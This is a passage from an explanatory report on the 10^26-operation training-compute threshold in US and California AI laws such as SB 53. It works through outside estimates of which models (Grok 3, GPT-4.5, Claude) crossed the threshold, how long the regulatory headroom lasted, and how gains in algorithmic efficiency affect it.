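| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | No such claims about following the framework |
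| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and notice of their rights | An anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency and incident rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, the Attorney General can't seek the law's civil penalty from a developer in the lighter tier, even though a start-up that fails to publish its report has broken the law. Employees of any frontier developer, however, can go to court themselves to enforce the whistleblower rules.

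Three hypothetical companies show how the tests combine. The first has $5 billion in annual revenue and has trained one model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under SB 53, even if its model is the best in the world. SB 1047's June version would not have covered it either. The April version would have covered it if algorithmic efficiency had doubled since 2024, because its model would then match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

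The second is a start-up with $40 million in revenue that used investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish the basic report, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If a company with $600 million in revenue bought control of it, it would become a large frontier developer. Under SB 1047, the start-up would have had the full set of duties if it had trained the model in 2024, when the run cost $139 million by Clark's figures. The same run 2.1 years later would have cost $69 million and brought no duties.

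The third company has $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, so it must meet every requirement in the table. SB 1047 would have put it in the same position as the start-up, because that bill's requirements depended on the model's cost, not the company's size. If the third company releases a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 does not require a report on it, though the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have.

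### Keeping 10^26 after models had passed it

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then, outside estimates put several models above 10^26, so SB 53 did not repeat the original approach of setting a threshold above every existing model.

Supporters described the number differently for the two bills. In June 2024 the Assembly committee wrote that SB 1047 concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A year later, Wiener said in his statement for SB 53 that the bill applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that these companies "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on the most advanced models. The bill's sponsors also put the spending at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars,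 in a letter printed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They argued that the bill would place no burden on smaller companies and ask little of large ones beyond what they already did voluntarily.

SB 1047 used 10^26 operations in 2024 to mark the next generation of models, and SB 53 used the same number in 2025 to identify the biggest companies already developing AI. The number suits the second purpose less well, because even at 2024 prices a training run of that size probably cost much less than the sponsors described, and the price was falling. SB 53's revenue test does more to keep the heavier duties on rich companies.

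The committee's July analysis gave little further reason for keeping the number. It noted that 10^26 matched the threshold in SB 1047 and was ten times the EU's figure. It also mistakenly described the threshold as operations "per second", a rate that would be a million times the executive order's threshold for computing clusters. The mistake has no legal effect because the law counts total operations.

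Lawmakers recognized that the number would miss some dangers, and the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. It did not mention cases like the first of the three invented companies, a rich developer whose leading model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

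## Which training runs crossed 10^26, and how outsiders know

Most of the outside estimates that put models above 10^26 before Newsom signed SB 53 come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models. By its central estimates, four models released between February and July 2025 crossed the threshold: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The evidence is fairly strong for the two Grok models, weaker for GPT-4.5, and close to guesswork for Claude Opus 4.

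Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's table of training compute since 2010, whose newest entry dates from September 2025. The labels, and the figure for Claude Opus 4, come from a list of models above 10^25 operations that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Label | Range for that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
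| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 5.0 × 10^24 to 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | High-precision | 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Low-precision | 2.1 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Not on the list | |
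| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 | Not on the list | |

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, defines three labels for the range around an estimate. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, and each range should contain the true value 90% of the time. The mid-2025 list has different names for the first two. In the table, "high-precision" is assumed to mean "confident" and "low-precision" to mean "likely". On that reading, Grok 3 is the only labeled model whose whole range lies above 10^26.

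The labels are imprecise, though, because each one reflects whichever is least certain of a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size. The range for GPT-4 extends past 10^26, but that is a poor reason to think the model crossed the threshold in 2023.

There is much less evidence for 2026. A summary by Epoch AI that links to data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although that statement may be older than the data. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more operations than GPT-4.5. That would put GPT-6 above 10^26, but the forecast was based on OpenAI's incentives and growing supply of chips, not on details of an actual run.

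### How Epoch estimates a total

Epoch prefers to count operations from a model's parameters and training tokens, using the standard formula. This works well when the developer publishes both numbers, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, whose total is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If those numbers are missing, Epoch estimates the total from the hardware, taking 30–50% as the typical utilization for large runs.

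When Epoch knows too little about the hardware as well, it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch hid the true figure for several models in turn and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure, and the one for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low.

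This last method overestimates the compute used by developers with unusually efficient algorithms, because their models get high scores from little compute. Epoch tried to limit this bias by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, or for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved enough by that model's release that they would have distorted the result. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

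On the mid-2025 list, Epoch calculated some models' training totals from parameters and data, and all of those totals were below 10^26 operations. The largest was 5.2 × 10^25, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. All the estimates above the threshold are therefore based on hardware, benchmark scores or looser reasoning.

### Grok 3, step by step

Grok 3's training run is the easiest of the large ones to check, because xAI used a single, well-publicized cluster. According to data-center figures from Epoch AI, the Colossus site had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in early September 2024 and of 200,000 on 17 February 2025, the day Grok 3 came out. Pre-training ended before the release, so most of the added chips probably came too late to add much to the training compute.

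Without the data-sheet shortcut, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 is therefore almost exactly the size that the 2023 executive order required owners to report. The length of the run is less certain. There were five and a half months between early September and the release, so three months of training is a reasonable guess. At 40% utilization, 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) gives:

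100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Epoch's figure of 3.5 × 10^26 would take about 100 days on the same assumptions. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 90 days, 40% utilization, 16-bit arithmetic | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 30% utilization | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 50% utilization | 3.9 × 10^26 |
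| 60 days | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Only half the chips | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit arithmetic throughout | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Post-training adds 30% | 4.0 × 10^26 |

No single plausible change to the assumptions brings the Grok 3 estimate below the threshold. With the other assumptions unchanged, the run would have to have lasted less than 29 days, or utilization would have to have been under 13%. Several pessimistic assumptions together would put it below the threshold. For example, half the chips running for 60 days at 30% utilization gives 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

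Number format makes the largest difference in the table, because an H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The executive order, SB 53 and Epoch all count an operation the same way in either format, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can do up to twice as many countable operations with the same chips in the same time. An outsider who doesn't know the format may be wrong by that factor. The format doesn't matter if the numbers of parameters and tokens are public, because the standard formula gives the same total either way.

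Musk's statements allow a second estimate of Grok 3's training compute. Before the release, he wrote that pre-training had finished "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 operations, which would put Grok 3 at 3 × 10^26. The two Grok 3 estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch's Grok 2 figure also relies partly on statements from xAI and Musk. But if Musk's multiple is right, Grok 3 could be below the threshold only if Grok 2 took less than 10^25 operations, a third of Epoch's estimate. Epoch lowered its own Grok 3 figure from 4.6 × 10^26 on the mid-2025 list to 3.5 × 10^26 in the later table, which is still well above the threshold.

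Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. At 30–50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that would produce 2.7 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's figure of 5 × 10^26 would require about 56% utilization or some use of 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch derived the hours from what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, so an error in the Grok 3 estimate could carry over to Grok 4. It also warns that xAI's statements are often vague. Even so, utilization would have to fall to 11% before 246 million hours produced less than 10^26 operations.

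### Why a model can fall on either side

Epoch's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, but its later table put it at 2.1 × 10^26, above it. Epoch based the first figure on benchmark scores, and GPT-4.5 seems to have been a disappointing model for its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You suggests that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If GPT-4.5 did underperform for its size, its scores would have led Epoch to underestimate its training compute.

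Hardware evidence supports the higher figure. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate to conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of both ranges give 86 million chip-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization but only 9.3 × 10^25 at 30%, just short of the threshold. The high ends give 7.1 × 10^26 at 50% utilization. Epoch put only a 10% chance on a cluster smaller than 40,000 chips and a 10% chance on a run shorter than 90 days, so both being at or below the low end is unlikely. GPT-4.5 very probably crossed 10^26, though the evidence doesn't quite rule out that it fell short.

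The evidence that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold is much weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost "a few $10M's to train", which Epoch took to mean roughly 1–4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch then reasoned that Claude Opus 4 was a larger model from a later generation and probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The threshold is twice the bottom of that range and half the top, and Epoch's single estimate, 1.5 × 10^26, is above it. On this evidence, Claude Opus 4 is only slightly more likely than not to have crossed the threshold.

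Statements about cost are a weak basis for estimating training compute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's comments suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch concluded that the total compute was between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, a ninefold range that extends up to the threshold.

Epoch judges that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, but it gives no figure for GPT-5. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5 would fall under a 10^26 rule. If GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 could have used half as many and still crossed the threshold.

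Even with perfect information about the hardware, outsiders could still doubt whether a model crossed 10^26, because there are different ways to count training compute. Epoch records fine-tuning separately from a model's main training total, while SB 53 adds the two together. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. Adding that to a base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations gives a total between 8.1 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26. The same model could therefore be listed below 10^26 in Epoch's database but exceed the threshold under SB 53.

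Synthetic data raises a similar question. Developers can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the larger one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations on text from a model that took 2 × 10^26. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^25 without the larger model's training and 2.6 × 10^26 with it.

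Outsiders can also overestimate a run's compute if they multiply all of a cluster's chips by all the days it was busy. A cluster that is busy for 90 days may spend some of that time on experiments, restarts or other models.

### The dispute over SB 53's coverage in 2025

Given this uncertainty, policy analysts disagreed about whether any model had crossed SB 53's threshold when Newsom signed the bill. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* said that "no current foundation models meet this threshold" and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported that outside analysts estimated a few models had crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow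 soon.

The Carnegie account is better because it fits the estimates for Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 and makes clear that outside analysts produced those estimates.

Someone who distrusted those estimates might have defended the first half of the Brookings claim, since developers had not published totals to settle the matter. But the second half is wrong even on the most reliable data. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" would mean that the largest runs of 2025 took 10^24 operations at most. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, and figures Meta published put its total less than a factor of three below the threshold. GPT-4, released two and a half years before SB 53, was only about a factor of five below.

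The Brookings article also estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that no model qualified. If no finished model qualified, the law could have covered those companies only if each had a training run above 10^26 under way, which the article did not argue.

Outside estimates, including Epoch's, have no legal force. A company's duties depend on its own compute total, which it can work out from its logs. The uncertainty mainly affects everyone else, including legislators who want to know how many models a proposed threshold would cover.

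### What developers and filings disclose

No developer appears to have publicly stated a training total above 10^26 for a named model. Musk came close when he described Grok 3's total as a multiple of an earlier model's, but xAI had not published the earlier total either. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models below 10^26, which suggests that at least one was above, but it did not identify which.

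Some companies used to disclose more. Inflection AI gave the training compute of Inflection-2, 10^25 operations, when it announced the model in November 2023. Epoch had enough information on the parameters and data of several other models, including some from Meta and Nvidia, to calculate their training compute with little guesswork.

SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model, but the report does not have to include the number of operations. A published report is at most a hint that a model is above the threshold, because a cautious company may publish the same kind of document for every model it releases. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that large developers can also redact information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The federal government may have learned more from its 2024 survey, but the answers are confidential.

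Outsiders can see computing capacity much better than they can see how companies divide it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 one site could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is over 4 × 10^26 operations a month, so a company using the whole site for one run could pass the threshold in about a week. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027.

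But a company with that much capacity may never use it for one very large run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, this would buy about 3.6 × 10^27 operations, or 36 times the threshold. Epoch's inputs for GPT-4.5 imply that its final training run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The rest of the money went to other models and to experiments, most of which never led to a release. Satellite images and company accounts can show that a developer could have crossed 10^26 many times over, but not that any particular model did.

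### The projected count and the known count

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. For the start of 2027, it projected about 10 in its "conservative" scenario, in which investment levels off, and about 80 in its "aggressive" scenario.

To produce these numbers, Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they had been in the past, and counted how many would exceed each threshold. In the main projection, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

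Fewer models are known to have passed 10^26 than projected. Epoch's table of estimates, which runs to September 2025, contains three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Counting Claude Opus 4 would make four, and six more would have had to appear in the last three months of 2025 to match the projection. The largest known run has also grown more slowly than projected. At 4.6-fold a year, the record would have risen from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 in July 2025 to about 2.3 × 10^27 a year later, but Grok 4 still held it in Epoch's 2026 summary. That summary contains no count of models above 10^26, so no published figure can be compared directly with the projection of 30. The public data look closer to the conservative scenario.

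The true number may be higher, because Epoch can count a model only if it can estimate the training compute, and for many leading models it can't. Eight of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list had no compute figure, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Epoch was fairly sure that each of the eight took more than 10^25 operations, but any of them could have taken more than 10^26 without being counted. If developers publish less about their largest models, the true number can rise without changing the known count.

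Epoch's count is also lower than the number of releases that might need a report under SB 53. Epoch counts a base model and all the post-trained models a developer builds on it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. It does this partly because variants are hard to track, and it acknowledges that some laws may count each one separately. A developer that trained one base model above 10^26 operations and released three post-trained versions of it would add one model to Epoch's total, but might have to file three reports with California.

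## How long the headroom lasted

When President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, GPT-4, the largest model then public, had taken about a fifth of 10^26 operations to train. Training compute was growing so fast that this headroom should have run out in about four months, but it lasted almost 16. The first model to cross the threshold took about 3.5 times 10^26 operations to train.

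### From headroom to time

Suppose the largest run so far took C operations, and the size of the largest run grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the largest run takes C × g^t operations. Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for t gives:

years to crossing = ln(threshold ÷ largest run) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so even a large increase in a threshold adds relatively little time. At fivefold growth a year, doubling a threshold adds about five months, and multiplying it by ten adds about 17 months. Likewise, an error of a factor of two in the size of the largest run shifts the answer by only about five months.

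Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates from past runs that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold. The estimate has changed little since May 2024, when Epoch recommended 4–5-fold a year as the baseline for forecasts. The current figure also fits Epoch's spending data. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year, which together imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year.

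### The 2023 threshold

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Epoch still estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. At fivefold growth:

ln(10^26 ÷ 2.1 × 10^25) ÷ ln(5) = 1.56 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.97 years

That puts the crossing in early March 2024. By the date of the order, 7.6 of those 11.6 months had already gone by.

| Yearly growth | Trend on the date of the order | Trend reaches 10^26 | Time left after the order |
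|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 5.0 × 10^25 | Late April 2024 | 6.0 months |
| Fivefold | 5.8 × 10^25 | Early March 2024 | 4.1 months |
| Sixfold | 6.5 × 10^25 | Late January 2024 | 2.9 months |

Counting instead from the day of the order, when GPT-4 was still the largest known model, gives 11.6 months of headroom. That figure leaves out any growth since March that the public hadn't yet seen. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra five weeks after the order, and Epoch estimates that its training took 5.0 × 10^25 operations, much closer to the trend than to GPT-4.

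xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, 15.6 months after the order and 23 months after GPT-4. The fivefold trend had by then reached 4.7 × 10^26. Epoch's original estimate for Grok 3 was almost exactly on that line, and its current one is about a quarter below it, which amounts to being two months behind. So the trend gave a fairly good estimate of Grok 3's size, but its date for the crossing was almost a year too early.

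### Why the crossing came late and then overshot

The growth rate describes a smooth trend across a group of leading models, but the record for the largest run rises in jumps. After Gemini 1.0 Ultra, no known model set a new record for 14.4 months. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations each. Grok 3 then used seven times as many operations as Gemini, which works out to almost exactly fivefold growth a year.

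If every new record were seven times the last and a new one arrived every 14.5 months, growth would also average fivefold a year. A smooth line through the records on their release dates would reach a given threshold somewhere between two of them. No model would actually cross the threshold until the next record, about seven months later on average and 14.5 at most, and that record would be well above it. When the starting point is a record-setting model like GPT-4, the formula's result is therefore better read as an earliest date than as a best guess.

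Jumps happen partly because a much larger run needs a much larger cluster. xAI's Colossus cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Musk wrote that the project took 122 days, so it began in early May, about two months after the fivefold trend reached 10^26.

Even a company with enough chips may not want to use them on one run. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Using about half of them on one run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said.

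Progress toward 10^27 operations seems to be following the same pattern. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 10^27 in December 2025, but Epoch AI's 2026 summary lists no run that large, and Josh You did not expect one until 2027. At least one company now appears to have enough hardware. Epoch estimates that the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, which could do 10^27 operations in about 19 days at 40% utilization.

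Fivefold growth may also be hard to sustain. Epoch finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run kept growing fivefold, its share of that new computing power would have to double every year.

### Dating the crossing by training

A training run passes the threshold before the model is released, and the executive order's reporting duty began even earlier. If xAI started training Grok 3 as soon as Colossus came online, the run would have passed the threshold after about 29 days at 40% utilization, around the start of October 2024. If the run instead lasted 100 days and ended just before the release, it would have passed the threshold in early December. Either way, the run passed the threshold 11 to 13 months after the order.

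Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before Grok 3 came out. No model released while the order was in force is known to have crossed the threshold, but Grok 3 very probably crossed it during training, before the order was revoked.

The formula still fails if it uses training dates instead of release dates, because GPT-4 was also trained before its release and its date moves back too. If OpenAI finished training it six months before the release, for example, the fivefold trend would have reached 10^26 in September 2023, before Biden signed the order.

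Other changes to the assumptions affect the estimated growth rate much more than the date:

| First crossing | Time from the order | Yearly growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, current estimate | 15.6 months | 4.3-fold |
| Grok 3, half the current estimate | 15.6 months | 3.0-fold |
| GPT-4.5 | 16.0 months | 3.2-fold |
| Grok 4 | 20.3 months | 3.9-fold |

Halving the estimate for Grok 3 leaves it at 1.75 × 10^26 operations, still well over the threshold but far below the fivefold trend. GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3, so treating it as the first model over the threshold barely changes the date, though OpenAI may have trained it earlier and so crossed first. Even if both models fell short, Grok 4 crossed in July 2025. It is therefore fairly certain that the first release above the threshold came 16 to 20 months after the order. The evidence that training compute was still growing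 fivefold a year is weaker, because it depends heavily on the estimate for a single model.

### What forecasters expected

Most forecasts from 2023 and 2024 put the crossing too early or were too vague to score precisely. The Biden administration expected the threshold to cover the next generation of leading models. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 did cross it, but a round of leading models that included Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out below it first.

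The day after Biden signed the order, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as the companies most likely to train such models "in the next year or two". The timing was right, but the list left out xAI, then only a few months old, which was the first to pass the threshold, at least by release date.

Henshall's article in TIME also reported that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, a model would have crossed the 10^26 threshold in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4 and nine months before one actually did.

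The most accurate dated forecast was Rahman, Owen and You's, which projected a crossing during 2024. The first known model over the threshold was released about seven weeks after the year ended, though its training probably passed 10^26 operations in 2024. In May 2024, Epoch recommended four- to fivefold annual growth as a baseline for forecasts. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at either rate put the crossing before that recommendation, when no known model had yet reached the threshold. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have been more accurate, but the resulting date of May or June 2024 was still too early.

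The best chance to score a forecast formally was lost when Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether the government would find before 2026 that a model had reached 10^26 operations. Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question the day the order was revoked. Outside estimates suggest the forecasters were right that a model would reach the threshold, but the question depended on an official finding, and the government may never have made one.

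Forecasts of how many models would follow have mostly been too high, at least compared with the public count. Epoch AI later reported that when its staff estimated in July 2024 how many models would be above 10^26 by 2026, their 90th percentiles averaged 25. That was a high-end figure, so the three or four models known by September 2025 don't refute it. In April 2025, with two such models known, Kumar and Manning forecast 3 to 11 by the end of the year and 12 to 38 by the end of 2026. The known count just reaches the bottom of the first range. The second range can't be checked yet without a public count for 2026.

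### The headroom of each rule

California and the later federal proposals reused the number without raising it to restore the headroom it had in 2023. The table uses Epoch's estimates to compare the threshold with the largest public model on each date.

| Rule | Date | Largest known model | Headroom | First release above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order signed | 30 October 2023 | GPT-4 | 4.8-fold | 15.6 months later |
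| SB 1047 introduced | 7 February 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Twofold | 12.4 months later |
| Commerce reporting rule proposed | September 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Twofold | About 5 months later |
| SB 1047 vetoed | 29 September 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Twofold | 4.6 months later |
| AI Diffusion Framework issued | January 2025 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Twofold | About a month later |
| SB 53 signed | 29 September 2025 | Grok 4 | None | 7.4 months earlier |
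| RAISE Act signed | December 2025 | Grok 4 | None | About 10 months earlier |

The ratio stayed at two for more than a year, even as the time left before a model passed the threshold shrank. Among released models, the gap was still twofold in January 2025, as it had been in February 2024, but xAI had probably already trained Grok 3 past the threshold.

Lawmakers may also have thought they had more room than they did. In his statement for SB 1047, Wiener said the largest models used about 10^25 operations, which would mean tenfold headroom, or 17 months at fivefold growth a year. If Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is right, the headroom was only twofold, or about five months.

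SB 53 had no headroom when Newsom signed it, because Grok 4's estimated total was already five times the threshold. At fivefold annual growth, the formula gives minus one year. California would have needed a threshold of about 2.4 × 10^27 operations to match the executive order's 4.8-fold headroom.

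## Frontier models trained below the threshold

A higher threshold would have restored the headroom but would also have missed more of the models that reach frontier capability with less computation. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### What Anthropic disclosed

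Two Anthropic co-founders made the disclosure, Kaplan in his article on pacing AI development and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, on X. A Chinese report on both statements, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also includes McCandlish's remark that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to rapid improvements in algorithms. As a result, he argues, a model's total training compute is now a much worse guide to its capability than its pretraining loss. He also forecast that, as research gets more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

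Neither gave a total for any model or named the models below the threshold. "Most" counts every release equally, so small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 help make up the majority. The more important claim is that some models below 10^26 advanced the frontier, but because those models weren't named, outsiders can't tell how long they led.

The accounting method is also unclear. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the totals include post-training. If so, Anthropic's figures are close to the kind of total that SB 53 uses. But the totals also depend on other choices, such as how to count a model that a developer releases, trains further and releases again. If the first release took 8 × 10^25 operations and the extra training took 3 × 10^25, the second release's total under SB 53 is 1.1 × 10^26, which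 is above the threshold. A company that counted only the new training would put it at 3 × 10^25.

### Where the largest Claude models may fall

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's wording is compatible with its strongest models being above the threshold. He thinks training the Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more than 10^26 operations, and that training Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below the threshold would then include earlier Opus models, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

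The disclosure led Nesov to cut his own estimate for the Opus 4 models by about three-quarters. He had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens in all. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion. The standard formula gives:

old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 operations

new guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

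His hardware assumptions changed by about the same factor. He now assumes that Anthropic used the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit. Together, these changes cut the number of operations in a given time to a quarter. These are an outsider's guesses, and he adjusted them to fit what Anthropic had just said, so they show that the disclosure is plausible but don't confirm it.

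Readers also disagreed about what the disclosure meant for policy. backslashN called it very bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods give a threefold saving, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, which is roughly the threshold. On those guesses, another round of improvements would put a matching model well below the threshold.

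### Better algorithms

Kaplan names algorithmic progress as the main cause. This covers any improvement to training that doesn't require buying more chips, including changes to the model's design, the choice of data and the method of adjusting parameters. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that bases its predictions on only some of the preceding text. It performed about as well as standard models trained on over six times as many tokens. Under the standard formula, training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens takes a sixth of the operations.

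In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. They put models that had taken different tests on one scale of capability, so they could compare how much computation older and newer models needed to reach the same level. The table shows what that rate would mean for the threshold, alongside a slower and a faster one.

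| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^26 operations can match a model that took 5 × 10^26 | Operations needed in October 2023 to match 10^26 in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 18 months | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Sixfold | 11 months | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| Tenfold | 8 months | 1.0 × 10^29 |

At sixfold gains, a developer could have matched Grok 4, the largest known run, with 10^26 operations by about June 2026.

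The last column is much less reliable than the middle one because it assumes that the same rate held for three years and applies to runs of every size. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains why the second assumption is doubtful. Many improvements do little for small runs and much more for large ones. In his invented example, the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. A developer with a small budget would therefore gain less from the same discovery than a frontier laboratory.

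Any estimate of this kind also depends on how much computation each model took, which for leading models is usually an outsider's guess. If the guesses for recent models are too high, as Anthropic says they have been for its own, then efficiency has been rising faster than estimated.

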